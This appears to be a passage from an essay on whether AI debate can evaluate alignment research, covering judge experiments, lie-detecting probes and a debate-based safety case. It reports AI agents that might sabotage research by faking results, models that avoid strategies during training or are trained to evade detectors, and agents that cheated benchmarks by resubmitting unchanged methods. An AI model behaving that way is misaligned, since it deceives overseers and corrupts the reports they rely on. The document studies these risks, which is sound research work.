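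In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers chose the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft.

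Of the 92 people who each judged one debate, 38 (41.3%) picked the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) picked it afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched the other way. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate clearly moved judges toward the correct answer, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly above 50% for a group this size, and its difference from consultancy's 48.8% could also be chance. Judges who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most still chose the wrong statement. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

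AI judges got much less out of the same debates:

| AI judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma are statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate could add little. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones. When panels of copies of one model discussed a debate, members in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was correct than when it was incorrect. This is a mild form of the problem that nine judges are no better than one if they all make the same mistakes.

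### Every score needs an answer key

In all these experiments, somebody had the correct answer before scoring began. Carro and colleagues explain that if a question has no objective answer, researchers can measure whether a debate changed people's minds, but not whether it improved their judgement.

This requirement affects which questions researchers choose. One of Carro and colleagues' topics is how many quantum computers will be in operation by 2030. The true statement is that the consultancy McKinsey *estimates* there will be 2,000 to 5,000, and the false one is that McKinsey expects the first one by then. The correct answer depends on McKinsey's estimate, so a judge can get it right whatever happens in 2030. Rahman and colleagues likewise screened out claims whose truth depends strongly on when someone asks.

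The claim about probes would have to change in the same way. An experimenter could use the benchmark version today, but not the deadline version.

Scoring a debate therefore requires more than the first premise. The deadline version satisfies that premise because it has a definite answer, but nobody can score a debate about it until the 2028 test.

We can probably learn more about research claims from bad results on questions with known answers than from good ones. Arcadia Alignment argues that if debate training can't improve accuracy on tasks a program can mark, it almost certainly won't on fuzzier ones. This seems right for tasks that leave room for improvement. The weak results for AI judges that could already answer 85% or more of the questions correctly are much less informative.

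The positive results support only the inference that a critic can expose errors the judge is able to check, which makes the judge harder to exploit. A debate about probes could benefit in the same way if Alice misreported an AUROC or chose a cut-off using the same data she tested it on. None of these experiments included claims about whether an agenda would scale, so they provide no success rate for such claims. In particular, 70% accuracy on claims about COVID-19 doesn't mean that a verdict on an agenda has a 70% chance of being right.

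Forecasts that have since resolved would be better evidence. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had AI models forecast 202 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, taken from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models then read one another's forecasts and revised their own. They weren't competing to persuade a judge, so this was not a debate in the sense used here, but researchers could run a judged debate on the same kind of questions.

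### Can hidden answers stand in for unknown ones?

Defenders of these experiments can reply that the judge is in the same position whether or not somebody else has the answer. A person who hasn't read a story knows as little about its ending as a funder knows about the outcome of the 2028 test. Researchers call this approach sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. If a non-expert with the AI system's help can match the expert, then an expert with similar help might be able to go further. In practice, most debate experiments replace the expert with an answer key.

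This setup is a reasonable stand-in for cases where the relevant knowledge exists but the judge lacks it. A funder without technical training, asking whether published experiments support a claim about probes, is in much the same position as the judge who hasn't read the story. Specialists could settle the question, and the debaters can quote the papers.

Answering questions about a story is a poor stand-in for forecasting, because debaters making a forecast don't know the answer either. In the reading experiments, the debaters had the whole story and the judge could trust their quotations, but nobody can yet quote the results of a test to be run in 2028. When Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks without a hidden text in 2024, most of its advantage over the unaided judge disappeared. Elasky and colleagues did find gains when everyone saw the same problem, but the critics in their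 experiment could point to errors that the judge could confirm.

An answer key based on expert opinion also can't reveal mistakes that the experts share. If physicists had written the key in 1880, a debate that convinced judges that the aether exists would have counted as a success.

A better design would use past research questions that have since been answered, and hide the answers from both the debaters and the judge. For example, researchers could restrict them to what was known when *Did you lie?* came out, ask whether a better probe would soon work on models that deny having a hidden goal, and score the verdict against Hollinsworth and colleagues' later results. The debaters would have to be models whose training data ends before those results appeared. One such question would prove little, but a few hundred could show whether debate improves forecasts about research. The questions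 would still mostly concern developments over months, on models that researchers could safely test.

### What Julian Michael found missing

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, reviewed the evidence in a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*. At the time, the positive results came mainly from one kind of reading test, and debate hadn't helped on questions without a hidden text. The experiments also measured whether judges became more accurate, whereas the aim is to train models that are robustly truthful. Michael found that models weren't very good at debating or judging, and expected debate to need as much human feedback and investment as developers already put into ordinary training from human feedback.

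Experiments from 2026 partly fill these gaps. Elasky and colleagues found gains on problems that the judge could see in full, and Kenton and colleagues showed that debate can make the trained model itself more accurate. But a higher score on contest problems doesn't show that a model is robustly truthful. Kenton and colleagues leave effects on deception and scheming to future work.

Michael also doubts that solving debate would solve alignment. What people ask for may differ from what they want, which may differ from what they would want after careful reflection. No outside observer has a set of correct answers for measuring either difference. Michael suggests experiments in which an AI system helps people work out what they want, and the people later say whether the new description is better. Michael accepts that the system could manipulate people into saying so, and thinks researchers would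 have to work out when that approval can be trusted. A developer who used a debate to decide what counts as an adequate probe would face the same difficulty.

For fuzzy tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth. Researchers could then run training experiments on research proposals or forecasts without waiting for results. This would work well if the stronger judge were much more reliable than the training judge, but the AI models that Baig and colleagues tested were poor judges of safety proposals. If the stronger judge overrated experiments on small models, the training experiment would score that mistake as correct and penalise a debater who argued against it.

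## What can debate still settle about a research agenda?

A debate could already settle some of the many smaller claims that Alice's case for a pass would contain, although the deadline version of the claim about probes has to wait for the 2028 test. The claims a debate could settle now fall into four kinds, depending on what the judge has to check at the end.

| Kind | Subclaim | What a debate would deliver |
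|---|---|---|
| Mathematical or computational | If the cut-off is the highest score among 299 independent innocent steps, there is a 95% chance that the probe will flag at most 1% of new innocent steps from the same source. | A proof with no false step |
| Mathematical or computational | The probe adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. | A correct total |
| Experiment someone can run now | With a cut-off from separate data, the published probe catches 90% of side-task steps on the largest Qwen3.5 model. | One test to run |
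| Experiment someone can run now | An earlier probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. | One result to replicate |
| Dated forecast | A probe built by the published method will pass the same test on the most capable open-weight model of December 2027. | A probability to score a year early |
| Dated forecast | The developer of the 2028 model will report having trained it to evade probes. | A probability to score in 2028 |
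| Judgement of relevance or weight | The improvement of probes on larger models so far is relevant to the 2028 model. | An opinion with no guarantee |
| Judgement of relevance or weight | All the evidence together makes a pass at least 80% likely. | An opinion with no guarantee |

The claim about 299 steps has a short proof. Consider the score that only 1% of innocent steps reach. The chance that all 299 sampled steps score below it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If at least one step reaches it, using the highest sampled score as the cut-off flags at most 1% of new innocent steps. A judge can follow this proof unaided or have Lean check it. Debate becomes useful when a derivation has thousands of steps and Bob can point to the false step. The proof doesn't show how many side-task steps such a strict cut-off would miss.

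The claim about added computation is a sum, like the count of primes, so Alice can get it wrong by leaving something out. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' method, the probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The model has to process that question and a ready-made answer after every step. Suppose a typical step is 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long. If the question and answer add 20 tokens, they use up the whole 1% before the probe's own computation is counted. Bob can point to the missing item, and the judge can confirm it from the published method.

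When a claim rests on experiments, debate mainly helps the judge choose which result to check. If Alice cites forty experiments, Bob can name the one he trusts least, and the judge needs one replication instead of forty. The 96% figure that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 shows how much one check can change. *Did you lie?* could match it only by copying a discrepancy in the released code, which set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, whereas the published method averaged the scores within each response first. With the cut-off set by the published method, the probe caught 73.2%.

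A replication settles a dispute only if both sides accept the same measure. On models trained to lie, the same kind of probe had a median AUROC of 75%, well above chance, but a median balanced accuracy of 52%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so random guessing scores 50%. Alice could correctly cite one figure and Bob the other. The deadline version avoids this problem because it specifies both error rates and the source of the cut-off.

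A debate about a forecast produces a probability, which provides little information about the agenda until the result is in. The forecast for December 2027 is useful because its result arrives a year early, and either debater can then cite it as an experiment. The forecast about evasion matters because *Did you lie?* didn't test any model trained to fool the detectors. But if a developer did such training without reporting it, the forecast would count as false, so wording that makes a claim easy to score can also move it away from what people want to know.

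Judgements are the hardest part to settle. *Did you lie?* tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four did better on more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that probes improved with scale, and took this to suggest that they will remain effective on future models. Bob can reply that three of the four detectors in *Did you lie?* got much worse on models trained to lie, and that the paper didn't test whether the trend holds for such models. Alice can answer that the 2028 test also uses instructed agents. All of these facts are correct, but the judge still has to decide how much weight to give the trend.

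Breaking the overall judgement into parts doesn't remove this problem. An appendix to *Did you lie?* tries this on a claim of the form "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape its developer's control". The argument rests on a measured rate of missed lies and on assumptions about how that rate carries over to real use. One is that the model doesn't make its lies easier to catch during tests, and another is that the tests put as much pressure on the detector as training a frontier model would. A debate can expose these assumptions, but someone still has to judge how plausible they are.

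Even the 2028 result wouldn't show whether 80% was the right probability, because a probe with a 40% chance of passing would also pass fairly often.

### Refuting an argument without settling the conclusion

Suppose Alice's case depends on the 96% figure and Bob shows that the correct figure is 73.2%. He has refuted her argument, but probes may still pass the 2028 test for reasons she never gave. A funder with a written proposal can therefore ask whether its argument holds as written, which is a narrower question than whether the agenda will scale. Bob can show that the argument fails by finding one false step. If he finds none, that is weaker evidence that the argument holds, because he may have missed one.

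Irving and colleagues point out that AI debate is very different from competitive debating, where debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. In AI debate, refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. They worry that judges will find this unintuitive. If a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one.

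With research claims, the judge may be right to accept a conclusion even after one of the reasons for it has been refuted. If Alice gives three independent reasons for expecting a pass, refuting one leaves two. The rule that Bob wins by refuting any one premise works only if Alice says beforehand which premises her conclusion needs. Otherwise Bob can win by refuting an inessential premise, or Alice can call any premise inessential once he has refuted it.

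Irving and colleagues measured the value of such a commitment in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels that two debaters revealed in turn. One debater supported the correct digit, and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. In one version, the dishonest debater won if the judge chose any wrong digit. In the other, it had to name a wrong digit at the start and stick to it.

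| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar not committed | Honest debater wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Images of digits differ greatly from research proposals, but commitment helps for a reason that applies to both. A liar who has to stick to one story has fewer possible arguments for the honest debater to answer. A funder could get some of this benefit by asking Alice for a complete written argument before Bob sees any of it.

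### Claims that depend on an assumption

Alice can also leave a disputed assumption open and defend only what follows from it. She might argue that if innocent steps from the 2028 model score like those in her sample, the probe will raise few false alarms. The proof about 299 steps supports this conditional claim almost directly, and nobody has to agree first on whether the 2028 model's steps will score that way.

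The result is more useful when the assumption is more likely to hold. Suppose a debate establishes that a pass is 95% likely if the assumption holds. For a funder who gives the assumption an 80% chance, the probability of a pass is at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. It could be as high as 96% if the probe would always pass when the assumption fails. A funder who gives the assumption only a 30% chance gets a range from 28.5% to 98.5%, which is almost no information. But the two funders now know they disagree about the assumption, and they may be able to design an experiment to test it.

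Conditional claims are easy to abuse because the condition can nearly repeat the conclusion. "If probes keep generalising to new models, they will pass" is almost certainly true but useless to a funder. Bob needs to be able to win by pointing this out. Alice could be required to name a result that, if observed before the 2028 test, would show her assumption to be false. For the claim about scores, she could promise to compare innocent steps from each new model with her sample.

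### Rewarding a debater who says that nobody knows

Irving and colleagues use a 100-move debate about who would win a long board game to show how a debater could justify claiming not to know the answer. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve in 100 moves. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question had a short answer; otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on later moves.

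Alice's claim is definite because it concerns only what 100 moves can show. A claim of ignorance about research could include a similar limit. "Nobody can know whether the probe will pass" is hard for Bob to dispute. It is much easier for him to dispute the claim that no experiment costing under $100,000 would move a well-informed forecast above 90% or below 10%. Bob can name an experiment, and if it is cheap enough, the funder can run it. If he can't name one, the funder has some reason to think that a small pilot won't settle the matter.

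The danger is that a debater can always win by pleading ignorance. Today's models will nearly always differ from the 2028 model in some untested way, and Alice could win every debate about future models by naming one such difference. According to Irving and colleagues, developers can detect this only in part. They would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a particular case in which an answer was available and Bob couldn't show it.

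Dated forecasts allow a partial remedy, because scoring can penalise needless caution. Suppose debaters give probabilities and lose the square of their error once the result is known. On questions where the evidence justifies 80%, a debater who says 50% loses 0.25 every time. One who says 80% loses 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 the other time, an average of 0.16, and so loses less over many questions. Judgements of relevance are never scored this way, so a debater who always pleads ignorance about relevance is not penalised.

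### A safety case that tolerates some errors

Developers can also use debate to train a model on thousands of questions, where a few wrong verdicts matter less than they would in a single decision. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what this kind of training could justify. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

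1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, at which neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a limit ε, because developers keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions and training it on the verdicts.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

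The fourth claim allows for errors but limits their effect. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, more than the agent could take in one run.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, ε is 1% and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. The agent would then take ten bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But an average of 1% could also mean 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others, so the limit has to hold within each run. Runs must also not build on one another, which is the purpose of the resets, though Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

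They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. A model could avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. They also warn that debaters may struggle to defend research taste and plans through deductive argument. They expect the protocol to return no answer if an argument is unstable. This protects the developer from a false answer, but the protocol would be of little use if it returned no answer to most research questions.

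*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the broader objection that alignment researchers tend to write safety cases after development, to justify deployment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly answers this objection, since its developers keep checking and retraining the agent while they use it.

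The sketch applies only where a few mistakes can do little damage, so it doesn't support a verdict on a single agenda. One mistaken decision to rely on probes for a very powerful model may do damage before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in such high-stakes settings. If the sketch's gaps were filled, debate training could produce an agent that usually reports experiments on probes correctly. People would still have to decide what those experiments imply about a much more capable model.

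### Starting with research that has a measurable result

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests first automating the research that is easiest to evaluate, and distinguishes three types. In "number-go-up" research, success means improving a clear metric. In normal science, researchers test ideas with experiments or check them with mathematics. In conceptual research, when researchers need the answer, they can only think and argue about it. By this definition, a forecast about the 2028 test is conceptual research now but becomes an empirical question once the test takes place.

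Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a much weaker one with philosophy or long-range forecasting. Much alignment research resembles normal science, so AI systems could take over that part first, then run large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the conceptual part. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce its recent results with the help of AI systems that have never seen them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate helps readers find them. Carlsmith doesn't assume that this will work, and doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowdworkers could judge new string theory even after listening to AI debates about it.

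There is now good evidence for the first half of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and built on one another's results. A separate program scored every method on three to five benchmarks and rejected any that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

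On all ten problems, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems. On each of the seven, the agents beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Still, the agents clearly made progress on problems that people care about.

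Benchmarks measured the results, so no human judge had to decide whether an argument was convincing. Even so, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. The researchers could define and detect the cheating because they had fixed the rules and measurements beforehand. An agent that writes a persuasive case for a research agenda has many more ways to mislead, and few of them break an explicit rule.

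The experiment also depended on people's judgement in choosing a varied set of benchmarks, because the methods didn't generalise when agents worked on only one. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they say their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A claim that one of these methods "will scale" would need the same judgement about future models as the claim about probes.

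The second half of Carlsmith's plan faces a related difficulty. Even if debate proves reliable on thousands of empirical questions, someone must decide whether it will also be reliable on conceptual ones, where nobody can check its answers. Bowkis and colleagues make the more general point that developers who train a model on easier substitute tasks can't directly measure whether its skills carry over to a task they can't evaluate. The developers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to evaluate the hard task.

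### Condensed evidence and finished projects

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to make the hard judgements more manageable. One is to condense a body of research into a few informative results, which could also make debates easier to judge. Instead of weighing 300 papers about probes, a judge might consider five experiments designed to capture what those papers found, and Bob could ask for a replication of any of them. The judge would still have to decide what the results imply about the 2028 model, but could keep all five in mind while doing so.

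They also propose testing oversight methods on finished research projects that the AI models have not seen. Researchers could give an agent the notes, drafts and code from the middle of a project and compare its next steps with what the human team did. They could also have a team of non-experts use AI to solve a problem that specialists have already solved, and vary how the team reviews its work. In another test, one group would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second group would try to find them with help from its own agent. If the papers were about probes, the hidden error could be a mistaken assumption they all share.

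These tests can use only projects that finished after the debaters' training data ends, and for the newest models there will be few. Bowkis and colleagues note that older, weaker models allow a larger set of projects, but results from weaker debaters may not carry over to stronger ones. Finished projects are also a biased sample, because they are mostly the ones that reached an answer.
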